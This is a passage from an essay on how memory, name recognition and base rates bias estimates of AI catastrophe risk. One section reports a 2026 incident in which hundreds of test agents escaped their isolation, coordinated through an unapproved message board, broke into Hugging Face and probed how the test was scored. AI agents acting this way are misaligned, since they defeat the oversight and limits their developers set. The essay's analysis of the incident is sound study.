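
A fair sample can still be too small. The recalled cases in the table come from groups of 40 to 60 people, and one person knows of far fewer. When Hertwig and colleagues asked individual students to compare cancers or infections, counting cases favoured one of the two diseases in only 24% of the pairs. In most of the rest, the student knew nobody with either. If a danger kills one person in a million each year, someone with 300 acquaintances would know an average of 0.009 victims over 30 years. That person would probably know no victims even if the danger were ten times as great, just as they would if it didn't exist.

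### What reaches memory about AI

People can judge how common some everyday harms from AI are by counting the cases they hear about. Someone whose friends use chatbots at work will hear about bad advice and invented facts roughly in proportion to how often they happen, though a programmer's friends will have different stories from a nurse's. Nobody knows a victim of an AI takeover, so examples of catastrophe have to come from the news or from fiction.

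Neither news reports nor films show events in proportion to how often they happen. Slovic and colleagues quote the pilot Richard Bach, who took a nervous young couple up for their first flight. All they knew about flying came from headlines about crashes, and they had never read a report of a small plane landing safely. Similarly, newspapers report when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, deletes a company's files, but not when it organizes them. Films are even less representative because their writers choose the events, and a story in which the machines work properly and no one is hurt is hard to sell.

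In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang apply the availability heuristic to AI, suggesting that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots will think AI is more dangerous, and that a film about helpful robots will have the opposite effect. They add that people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly. Frequent headlines about extinction could therefore make AI seem more dangerous than it is, and a company's repeated safety advertising could make its products seem safer than they are.

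This is a reasonable conjecture, but Davies and Roy-Stang present no new data on how large such effects are or how long they last. They propose asking people about their first and latest encounters with the idea of advanced AI, and checking whether those predict current views better than the encounters in between. But people who now fear AI may remember their first encounter as more frightening than it was. A better experiment would randomly assign people to different films or news stories and ask them a month later to estimate the risk.

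Pachur's results suggest two conflicting predictions for such an experiment. If people ignore the news when they estimate deaths from tornadoes, they might also ignore films when they estimate the danger from AI. But people in those studies could rely on deaths they knew of instead. Nobody knows of any deaths from an AI catastrophe, so the news and films may have much more influence. The second prediction seems more likely to me, but it is a guess, because those studies didn't ask about a risk of this kind.

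Warnings have made a remote danger seem large before. In the 1970s, researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, said that a newly created organism might escape. At first they were praised for being responsible. But according to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received", and people began to talk as if laboratories already contained dangerous creatures. The field's leaders soon regretted mentioning the subject. Slovic and colleagues conclude that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier whatever the evidence shows. One episode is weak evidence for this, and the DNA researchers had an interest in blaming the publicity.

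Heavy coverage doesn't always make the public more concerned. In the AI Digest survey, the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem stayed below 1% in 2025. This question can miss a rise in concern, because a person can be quite worried about AI and still name inflation. But the result does suggest that a year of AI headlines didn't change most people's priorities.

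### Floods nobody remembers

People can underestimate a danger when no examples come to mind, and the best evidence for this comes from floods. Yudkowsky notes that people decline flood insurance even when government subsidies make it cost much less than the damage they should expect. In the 1960s, the geographer Robert Kates studied people who lived and worked on flood plains, and called them "prisoners of their experience". He found that they had trouble imagining a flood worse than any they had seen, and took recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to prepare for.

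Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, so insurance at $300 a year is a bargain. But a family that lives there for 20 years has an 82% chance of never having such a flood. Most families in such houses will therefore remember nothing worse than a wet cellar, and will think $300 a year is a lot to pay for insurance. Some people who decline insurance may have other reasons, such as being short of money or expecting government help after a flood. But memory seems to matter too, because people buy much more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, then less and less as they forget it.

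Protection against small disasters can leave people less prepared for large ones. Yudkowsky cites research on dams and levees, which make floods less frequent. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the floods that do get through cause so much more damage that the yearly average rises. AI companies might produce a similar effect if they train their systems to stop making small, visible mistakes without fixing whatever would cause a large one, because users would then see fewer warnings.

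People also give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has pointed out to them. Slovic and colleagues showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each would explain. Some students saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have raised the share for "all other problems" from 8% to 47%, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

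Human extinction is an extreme case of a flood that nobody remembers. Yudkowsky argued that people may underestimate it because it has never happened, and Davies and Roy-Stang repeat the argument for AI. It is true that the lack of examples tells us very little. If advanced AI had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of the past four years, there would still be a 96% chance that nothing had happened. But it doesn't follow that people's estimates are too low, because films and warnings put imaginary examples where the real ones are missing. One person hears "AI catastrophe" and thinks of a film. Another thinks of a chatbot that can't count the letters in a word, and treats that as the worst AI can do. The first may guess too high and the second too low, and both are using the same shortcut. (A third person remembers the film too, and dismisses the danger because it sounds like one.)

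This makes "availability bias" a poor argument for either side. Anyone who cites it to argue that an estimate is too high has to show which vivid examples raised the estimate and that missing examples didn't lower it by as much.

### One break-in, and how much to learn from it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

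It is hard to imagine an easier AI incident to remember. But what a reader should learn from it depends on how likely such an incident was under rival views of AI. Suppose one view is that control is hard, so companies will keep failing to hold capable agents to the limits they set. The other is that control is manageable, so such failures will be occasional and companies will fix them. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply the odds between the two views by

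Strength of the evidence = chance of the incident if control is hard / chance of the incident if control is manageable

Take a reader who starts with a 10% belief that control is hard. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 1% if it isn't, which makes 2.9% overall. She also thinks that if control is hard, an incident like this one was 80% likely by the end of 2026. The rest depends on how likely she thinks it was if control is manageable:

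| Chance of the incident if control is manageable | Strength of the evidence | New belief that control is hard | New chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 64% | 13.2% |
| 20% | 4 | 31% | 6.8% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 13% | 3.5% |

The case for the bottom row is that the agents were in a hacking test, so breaking into things was their job, and weak barriers around the test let them reach the wrong target. A careless company could set up equally weak barriers around agents that are otherwise easy to control. The case for a higher row is that nobody had asked the agents to organise themselves or investigate the scoring, and people who thought control was manageable would have been unlikely to predict that hundreds would do so. The middle row seems a sensible compromise. It more than doubles her estimated probability of catastrophe, which stays below 7%.

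The number 700 makes the story more alarming, but the agents' actions aren't 700 separate pieces of evidence. The agents were in the same test and read the same messages, so whatever led one to join probably led many others to join too. Similarly, a hundred articles about the break-in are still about one event, although an investigation like METR's can strengthen or weaken the evidence by adding facts.

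A good way to check the numbers is to imagine that nothing had happened. With the figures in the middle row, a year without any such incident would have been four times as likely if control is manageable as if it is hard, and should have lowered the reader's belief that control is hard from 10% to 2.7%. Someone who would have ignored a quiet year can't treat the break-in as strong evidence, because if an incident tests the two views, its absence does too.

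The reader also needs to know how many tests companies ran without trouble, which the news rarely mentions. Suppose the chance of a serious break-out is 1 in 100 per test if control is hard, and 1 in 1,000 if it is manageable. After 50 tests, the chance of at least one break-out is 39% on the first view and 5% on the second, so hearing of one favours the first view by a factor of about eight. After 2,000 tests, at least one is almost certain on the first view and 86% likely on the second, so the factor falls to about 1.2. If she also learned that there had been exactly one break-out in those 2,000 tests, the evidence would strongly favour the view that control is manageable, because she would expect two break-outs on that view and 20 on the other. The same vivid story can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how many tests were run, which perhaps only the companies know.

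Knowing that an event happened also makes it hard to judge how likely it seemed beforehand. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood at a drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% thought it so likely that the city had been negligent. Readers who now feel that the Hugging Face break-in was bound to happen, whichever view they hold, can check that feeling against forecasts written before July 2026.

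The break-in is much more direct evidence of what AI can do than of the risk of catastrophe. It shows that AI agents can work together to break into a real company's systems, whatever one thinks about the long-run danger. It also gives companies a reason to isolate their tests better, even if they think the chance of catastrophe is tiny.

Someone who reacts to the story's vividness will probably be very worried in July and much less worried by December, just as people drop their earthquake insurance when the last earthquake fades from memory. But the evidence doesn't weaken with time, so a reader who had good reason to raise her estimate from 2.9% to 6.8% in July should still be at 6.8% in December, unless she has learned something new.

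## Is a familiar name a useful guide to AI's future?

People who can't think of an example may still recognise a name. Someone who has heard of only one of two AI companies will probably guess that it has the better technology. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, called this shortcut the recognition heuristic. Under their definition, a person who recognises only one of two options infers that it scores higher on whatever they want to judge. The rule gives no answer when they recognise both options or neither.

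People using the availability heuristic compare things they already remember. The recognition heuristic relies only on whether a name is familiar, so a person can apply it to a company they know nothing else about. If both names are familiar and the person picks the one they recognised faster, psychologists call that the fluency heuristic. Deferring to an expert requires some reason to think she knows the subject, such as a forecaster's good Brier score. A reader who prefers a forecaster to a stranger only because he has seen her name before is using the recognition heuristic.

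### When knowing less gives a better score

Two numbers decide how well the rule works. Recognition validity, α, is the share of pairs in which the recognised option really does score higher, among pairs with one recognised option and one unrecognised. Knowledge validity, β, is the share of pairs that a person gets right when they recognise both. If there are N options and the person recognises n of them, Goldstein and Gigerenzer's formula for the expected share of right answers over all possible pairs is

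f(n) = 2 × (n/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1) × α + (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × ½ + (n/N) × (n − 1)/(N − 1) × β

The first term covers pairs with one recognised option. The second covers pairs with none, where the person has to guess, and the last covers pairs with two. Suppose someone recognises five of ten companies and wants to say which company in each pair has the higher revenue. Let α be 0.8 and β be 0.6:

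| Companies recognised in the pair | Pairs | Share right | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Neither | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| All pairs | 45 | 69% | 31 |

A person who recognises all ten companies can never use the rule and gets only 60% right. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a less-is-more effect. They show that if α and β stay constant, some degree of ignorance beats full recognition whenever α is greater than β. But a person who recognises only one of the ten gets 56%, because most of their answers are guesses.

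The benefit disappears if α falls to 0.5, which makes recognition no better than a coin toss. The person who recognises five companies then gets about 52% right. Better knowledge also removes the benefit. With α back at 0.8 and β at 0.85, the person who recognises all ten companies gets 85% right and the one who recognises five gets 74%.

The effect occurs in real people as well as in the formula, though it is usually small. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 52 Chicago students to compare the populations of large American cities and of large German ones. Surprisingly, the students did about equally well on both, getting 71.1% right on American cities and 71.4% on German ones, even though they recognised only about half of the German cities. The BBC found a bigger difference when it asked radio listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) report in *The recognition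 heuristic* that 65% of listeners in New York and 82% in London correctly chose Detroit. This is weaker evidence, because the BBC used a pair that had already shown the effect.

### Why a name becomes familiar

Americans learn about German cities by reading about them, and newspapers mention large cities more often. For 83 German cities, Goldstein and Gigerenzer found that the number of Chicago Tribune articles mentioning a city had a correlation of 0.70 with its population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised it. Recognition and population had a correlation of only 0.60. Recognition therefore followed newspaper coverage more closely than it followed population, and big cities with little coverage, such as Essen and Dortmund, were less familiar than their size would suggest.

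The rule works only if the quality being judged affects coverage and coverage affects what people recognise. The first link can hold for one question and fail for another about the same names. In a study of Swiss cities described in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's review, recognition validity was 0.86 for population but 0.51 for distance from the centre of Switzerland. People seemed to notice the difference, since they chose the recognised city 89% of the time when judging population and 54% when judging distance.

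Publicity can also make a name familiar when nothing else has changed. Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed 16 residents of Munich the names of American cities in weekly sessions. By the fourth week, the residents judged a city they knew only from the experiment to be larger than one that was new to them 74% of the time. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. In another experiment, which the 2011 review describes, most people preferred a high-quality peanut butter in a blind tasting. They chose it only 20% of the time when its jar had an unknown label, but chose a low-quality one 73% of the time when its jar had a familiar label.

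### Tennis players and shares

City populations change slowly, whereas tennis players rise and fall within a few years. For that reason Serwe and Frings, whose study is *Who will win Wimbledon?*, expected recognition to fail as a way of predicting men's matches. They asked people which players they had heard of, ranked the players by how many people recognised them, and predicted that the better-known player would win. Herzog and Hertwig (2011), in *The wisdom of ignorant crowds*, compared the results with those for a later tournament:

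| Method | Correct in 2003 | Correct in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition by amateur tennis players | 72% | 68% |
| Recognition by students (2003) or laypeople (2005) | 64% | 67% |
| Official ranking, current year | 68% | 70% |
| Official ranking, past 52 weeks | 66% | 69% |
| Betting odds | 79% | 79% |

*Predicting Wimbledon 2005 tennis results by mere player name recognition* (Scheibehenne and Bröder, 2007) reports that name recognition, combined across both groups, correctly predicted 70% of the 2005 matches.

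So the crowd's recognition did about as well as the official rankings and clearly worse than the odds. Herzog and Hertwig also found that combining recognition with the rankings improved the Brier score on new matches from 0.212 to 0.204. Combining it with the odds made the score slightly worse, 0.161 instead of 0.158, presumably because people who bet on tennis already know which players are famous.

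One person's recognition was far less useful than the crowd's. The typical layperson in 2005 had heard of 8% of the players and could apply the rule to only 11% of the matches. If they guessed the rest, they would get 51% right overall. Pooling many people's answers fills these gaps and cancels some of the effect of accidental reasons for knowing a name, such as a scandal.

The results for shares are much less encouraging. In the late 1990s, Borges and colleagues, including Goldstein and Gigerenzer, asked 480 people in the United States and Germany which companies they recognised. Over the next six months, portfolios of the best-known shares beat the market in six of eight comparisons. But when Boyd repeated the study in a falling market, the best-known shares lost 14.75%, the market lost 4.54%, and the 20 least-known shares gained 16.27%. Lobão, Pacheco and Pereira (2017) recount both studies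 in *The use of the recognition heuristic as an investment strategy* and add their own, in which well-known European shares did worse than the market.

Andersson and Rakow (2007), in *Now you see it now you don't*, ran the broadest test, with 319 participants from three countries and shares from several stock markets. After six months, 176 of the portfolios made up of shares the participants recognised had beaten the average and 143 had not. After a year, 142 had beaten it and 162 had not. They concluded that choosing shares by recognition is a "near-random method".

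Recognition can be useful in business, however. Herzog and Hertwig cite a recognition validity of 70% for the revenue of German companies. A large company is likely to be well known, but investors already know that it is large, so its share price reflects this. To earn more than the market, an investor has to predict something that other investors have missed, and they are unlikely to have missed a famous name.

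### Do people rely on the name alone?

The main objection to the recognition heuristic is that people seldom use recognition by itself. In Goldstein and Gigerenzer's first test, 22 students chose the recognised German city as the larger one in 90% of the pairs where they recognised only one city. But people often know something else about a city they recognise, and that knowledge may also suggest that it is larger. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore taught another 21 students that German cities with a top-division football team are usually larger, and named some well-known cities without one. This information favoured an unrecognised city, which might have a team, over a recognised city known to have none. The students still chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases.

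Richter and Späth ran a similar experiment with American cities and international airports. Participants chose the recognised city 98% of the time when they had learned that it had an airport, and 82% of the time when they had learned that it had none. Richter and Späth concluded that recognition is one cue among several. In reply, Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined each participant's choices. Most had chosen the recognised city at least 97% of the time even when it had no airport, and the average had fallen because a minority behaved differently. They add that critics rarely test a precise alternative. They know of one study that did, and in it none of five models that combined recognition with other cues predicted people's choices better than recognition alone.

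The reply is good evidence that many people ignore what else they know, at least about cities. It comes from Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who invented the rule and both worked on the study of the five models. The objection still holds against any claim that everybody uses the rule, but they say they never made that claim.

People who ignore contrary evidence do well only if recognition is a good cue, and they can't always tell when it isn't. In one experiment in the 2011 review, the researcher chose mountains so that recognition was hardly better than chance at picking the higher one. People relied on it anyway, probably because it usually works for mountains.

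### Which AI company leads?

Comparing cities is a well-defined task, and *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* objects that it is hard to know how such results carry over to situations with more radical uncertainty. Which company has the strongest AI model today is also a fairly well-defined question. A strong model attracts users and journalists, which makes its developer's name familiar, much as revenue seems to do for German companies. I expect recognition to beat guessing here, though perhaps not by much.

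The rule's accuracy depends heavily on which companies are compared. Someone who has heard of Apple but not of Anthropic would infer that Apple has the stronger AI model. That would be wrong, because Apple is famous for its phones. Gigerenzer and Goldstein say that the rule needs a clear reference class, such as all the players at Wimbledon, and a fair sample of pairs from it. "Companies whose main business is developing AI models" is a better class than "technology companies". Pairs from the news are rarely a fair sample, since an unknown laboratory beating a famous one makes headlines because it's unusual.

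Even where recognition works, most people can do better by looking up published test scores, which are free, just as a tennis fan can do better by checking the betting odds. Recognition is most useful to someone who has to guess without looking anything up. It is a weaker guide to which company will lead in 2030 than to which one leads now, because a company may stay famous long after it has fallen behind, and a future leader may not exist yet.

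### Safety, expertise and the size of a risk

A company's safety could make it more or less famous. A large safety team might attract admiring coverage, but a serious accident attracts much more attention. A company that reports its failures openly may become better known for them than one that hides them. Because these effects oppose each other, α could easily be near 0.5, and it could be lower. At 0.4, the person in the earlier example who recognises five of ten companies would get 47% of pairs right, compared with an expected 50% from tossing a coin for every pair.

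Expert forecasters often become famous because a forecast came true, which can happen by luck. In a group of 1,000 people who each make a bold forecast about AI, 100 might be skilled, with a 30% chance of being right, while the other 900 have a 10% chance. On average, 30 skilled people and 90 others would be right. If journalists then made all 120 famous, three-quarters of the famous forecasters would have no special skill. A famous forecaster would still be more likely to be skilled than an unknown one (25% against about 8%), but that advantage shrinks if people also become famous for writing a popular book, running a large company or predicting doom in a memorable way. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, groups of experts and superforecasters differed so little in accuracy that no cue could have helped much in choosing between them. Judging an argument is a different task from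 picking the best forecaster, and an unknown name is a poor reason to dismiss an argument.

A chatbot's answers may also be biased towards famous names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how reliably 36 leading AI models recognised particular people and projects. A well-named side project could register more strongly with the models than a credential that only a few hundred people earn each year. The score is explicitly not a measure of merit. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found that language models also lean towards the more popular option when comparing things such as river lengths. Small models did this even when they had better information. Larger ones relied more on the numbers they had learned when those were reliable, and step-by-step reasoning helped models of all sizes. But nobody has reliable numbers for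 which AI company is safest, so even a good model might rely on fame instead.

The amount of coverage an AI risk gets may be unrelated to the size of the risk. There are no past AI catastrophes to report, so a danger's fame depends on films, campaigns, funding and whether it has a catchy name. Recognition also provides only a ranking. Even if the best-known danger were the largest, people couldn't infer from its fame whether its probability was 0.1% or 10%.

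### How to test fame as a cue

Nobody seems to have measured recognition validity for questions about AI companies, AI experts or AI risks, so the judgments above rest on analogy. A test for companies would be cheap:

1. List every company that released a general-purpose AI model in the past year, including the obscure ones.
2. Ask several hundred people which names they recognise, and record the answers before the outcomes are known.
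3. Score the companies on separate questions, such as their best result on an independent test now, the same result a year later, and serious safety failures relative to how widely people use their models.
4. Calculate α for each person and each question.
5. Check whether recognition improves on a forecast that uses only last year's ranking.

The last step matters because recognition might only repeat what the ranking already shows. The researchers would also need several years of results, because twenty companies make 190 pairs and one famous company appears in 19 of them. That company's success or failure alone could change α a good deal.

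The same method would work for experts who have answered the same forecasting questions, using their Brier scores instead of test results. For dangers, it would work only for those that have already caused harm, such as AI-enabled fraud or cyberattacks. A high α for those would be weak evidence about catastrophe, because their names would be useful cues thanks to news coverage of past cases, which reporters can't provide for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

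## Can a rule of thumb settle whether AI catastrophe deserves attention?

Nobody has time to study every danger they have heard of, so people use rules of thumb to decide which warnings to ignore. In 2019 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger suggested that many people in his field dismissed AI catastrophe because the case for it fails several rules that usually work well. He thought they might even be right to do so, since considering an argument properly already takes a lot of time. At first glance, he wrote, people who warn about AI can look like flat-earthers. His list had eight rules:

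| Reason to dismiss the warning | Why the rule often works |
|---|---|
| It comes from outsiders, not experts | People who know a field usually understand its dangers best |
| Warnings about new technology have a poor record | Most new technologies have made life better |
| Nobody can explain how it would happen | Someone can usually describe how a real danger works |
| It is straight out of science fiction | Writers choose ideas that entertain |
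| Nobody can test it | Mistaken beliefs survive when nothing can correct them |
| It is too extreme | Most changes are smaller than the boldest predictions |
| It doesn't fit personal experience | People who build a technology know its limits |
| It is too far off | Early plans rarely fit the problem that eventually arrives |

Krueger was describing how people react to the arguments when they barely know them, and he thought many of these reactions came from misunderstandings. One reader, a senior AI safety researcher, complained that some of the rules were deliberate strawmen. The complaint is fair because each rule has a sensible version that works under certain conditions. Several of those conditions had changed by 2026.

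The appeal to personal experience has held up worst over time. Krueger's imaginary sceptic cites the AI systems they train, which are "dumb as doorknobs", but the best systems can now complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. Suspicion of extreme predictions has also been a poor guide to AI capabilities, as the superforecasters' wrong forecast about the mathematical olympiad showed. It may still be sound for predictions of catastrophe, since a very capable AI need not be deadly.

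People who work in AI are also worried about catastrophe. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

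But experts disagree too much for anyone to simply adopt their view. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe that range from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. A survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

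The demand for a mechanism is now partly met. The news site Axios has published an explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), and the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can work together to get past limits people set for them. The weakest part of the mechanism is still the last step, extinction. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, sceptics argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote villages.

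One of Krueger's readers pointed out that the rule about testing combines two ideas. The first is that research goes faster when results come back quickly, which is true and puts work on catastrophe at a real disadvantage. The second is that people should believe only what tests have confirmed, but someone who does this can never act on a warning in time. Researchers can now test parts of the argument, such as whether AI systems deceive their testers, which also makes it harder to say that the problem is too far off to study.

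AI researchers did not get the idea of AI catastrophe from Hollywood. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines more intelligent than people might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. A link with science fiction is still a mild reason for doubt, because an exciting idea can become famous without any evidence behind it. But the link hardly matters once a person has looked at the evidence.

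### When a claim sounds silly

Several of Krueger's rules overlap with what *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, an essay on an Oxford University blog, calls the silliness heuristic. People glance at a claim's surface, decide that it's silly, and stop thinking about it. The essay was a response to headlines about a plan at Cambridge to study threats to humanity's survival, which newspapers had illustrated with red-eyed robots. It describes four ways in which a claim can seem silly:

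- It clashes with common sense or has too little credible support.
- Believing it would make no practical difference to the listener.
- Taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish.
- It is politically unacceptable, or discussing it might harm the community.

Of these, only the first, common sense, has much to do with whether the claim is true, and it is a poor guide to anything new because it comes from experience. A claim can also seem silly because of what people associate with it. For example, an article on AI risk may run under a picture of the Terminator even after a researcher has carefully explained that the danger looks nothing like that.

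Taking AI catastrophe seriously is now much less likely to make someone look foolish. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of this. That removes a bad reason for dismissing the claim, but its popularity is no more evidence for it than ridicule was evidence against it in 2012.

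People can't investigate everything that sounds silly. The essay compares an asteroid that might hit the Earth with a plot to summon demons. If astronomers disagreed widely about the asteroid, most people would pay for a better estimate, but hardly anyone would pay for research on demons. The essay suggests that the effort spent checking a claim should be proportional to how likely it seems, how much it would matter if true, and how much later effort the check could save. By that rule, AI risk deserves investigation, as the asteroid does, because experts disagree about it and the answer would change what many people do.

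### Twelve thousand years of progress

The feeling that AI catastrophe is silly often rests on a more serious argument. The total value of what people produce has grown for about 12,000 years, through plagues, famines and two world wars. Clever theories that predicted a collapse, such as Marx's theory of capitalism, have generally been wrong. Someone who thinks AI will end this growth therefore needs a very good reason.

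Humanity's long survival is evidence about old dangers. If humanity had faced a constant 5% risk of extinction in every century, it would have had only a 0.2% chance of lasting 120 centuries. Its survival therefore suggests that plagues, volcanoes and wars fought with spears were unlikely to kill everyone. It is much weaker evidence about a new danger, just as 30 years of driving without an accident is weak evidence of how well someone would fly a helicopter.

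The trend also measures production rather than human welfare. The American economy grew throughout the twentieth century while tractors and lorries replaced most of its working horses. If AI systems took control and built factories for their own purposes, production might keep rising without humans.

Economic growth has sped up over the millennia, and one simple curve fitted to the record reaches infinity in 2047. That date isn't credible, but someone who trusts the long-run trend can't use it to predict that the next few decades will be ordinary.

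### Which past cases count?

A more careful sceptic would use a base rate. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* argues that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the danger from technology should start there. Taken literally, this would mean that no evidence could raise the estimate, because under Bayes' rule a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a way around this problem. If something has happened k times in n similar cases, his rule of succession puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at

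(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, we thought every possible rate equally likely. The next table applies it to four reference classes. The number of centuries is a fair estimate of our species' age, but the other counts are rough and only illustrate the method.

| Reference class | Cases | Ended in extinction | Chance in the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries since our species appeared | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
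| Predictions of the end of humanity | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Major new technologies | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Other human species that lived alongside ours | 4 | 4 | 83% |

All four answers come from the same formula, but the highest is 2,500 times the lowest. When the class has few cases, much of the answer comes from Laplace's starting assumption. With 100 technologies instead of 20, the third answer would fall from 4.5% to 1%.

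Sceptics most often mention the class of failed predictions of doom. Every past prediction of human extinction would belong to this class however great the danger had been, because nobody would be here to record one that came true. Warnings of smaller disasters are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. Many were wrong, but the people who warned about asbestos and leaded petrol were right. Others can look like false alarms only because people acted on them and the worst never happened. In the 1970s chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase them out.

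The class of new dominant species also has problems. Researchers still dispute how much our ancestors contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals. The two species also competed for the same food and land, and nobody designed our ancestors to be useful to Neanderthals.

The choice between these classes depends on what advanced AI will be like. If it remains a tool that does what its users want, it belongs with steam engines and vaccines. If it becomes a set of agents that pursue their own goals better than people can pursue theirs, the rival species is a closer match. The two sides already disagree about which of these will happen, so choosing a single reference class decides most of the answer. A fair way to use the table is to give each class some weight. Even someone who gives 95% to the technologies and 5% to the rival species gets about an 8% chance of catastrophe. With 100 technologies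 in the class, the same weights give 5%, most of it from the rival species.

### What "outside view" has come to mean

People often call using base rates "taking the outside view." Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* that the phrase now does more harm than good. It originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at the statistics of similar ones. Kokotajlo had heard people use it for at least seven other things, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, adjusting an estimate by intuition to correct for a bias, and rejecting an idea because it sounds weird. Cotra's Biological Anchors model appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

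These methods don't have equally good records. Forecasting research supports using a reference class when there are many past cases and the new one closely resembles them. Kokotajlo complains that people treat other methods as if they had the same support. If someone says that AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view", they may have a data set or they may just find the idea weird, and a listener can't tell which. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class, though this was an impression from conversations, not a count.

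Kokotajlo also accepted Yudkowsky's criticism that people often call an analogy a reference class. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether AI differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another. A new kitchen renovation is much like the last hundred, so their average cost overrun is a good forecast. Advanced AI differs from the printing press at least as much as the printing press differs from the plough, so every row of the table is closer to an analogy.

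He suggests dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the method instead. He doesn't reject any of the methods, and says that even weirdness can be reasonable to consider in some situations. The advice is easy to follow, and it makes a disagreement easier to locate. Two people who both claim the outside view may discover that one is counting technologies and the other is deferring to a survey.

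### Superforecasters and experts on extinction

Careful people can remain far apart on AI risk, as the 2022 tournament shows. The final median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and least about nuclear war.

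The participants had months to persuade each other, with cash prizes for good explanations. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the effect in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
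| First private estimates | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 12 |
| Final estimates | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |

The gap in percentage points halved, mostly because the experts lowered their estimates, but those estimates were still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was reluctant to call even this persuasion, because the news at the time might have reassured the experts. He recalls an expert basing a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

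*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

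Neither group was a fair sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the dangers were not serious, so the most sceptical may be missing from the sample. Accuracy on the tournament's early questions was unrelated to views on long-run risk, so it doesn't help to choose between the groups.

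In a smaller study in 2023, debate had a better chance of changing minds. The study brought together 11 people who put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and 11 who put it at about 0.1%, and many of them spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. They came to understand each other's arguments but hardly changed their estimates. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, but expected even the best one to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point.

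Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance to AI outperforming people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group saw a 40% chance of an AI disaster on the scale of extinction or the loss of half the population within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when such a disaster might happen. Sceptics who hold these views have reason to think there is more time, but not to dismiss the subject.

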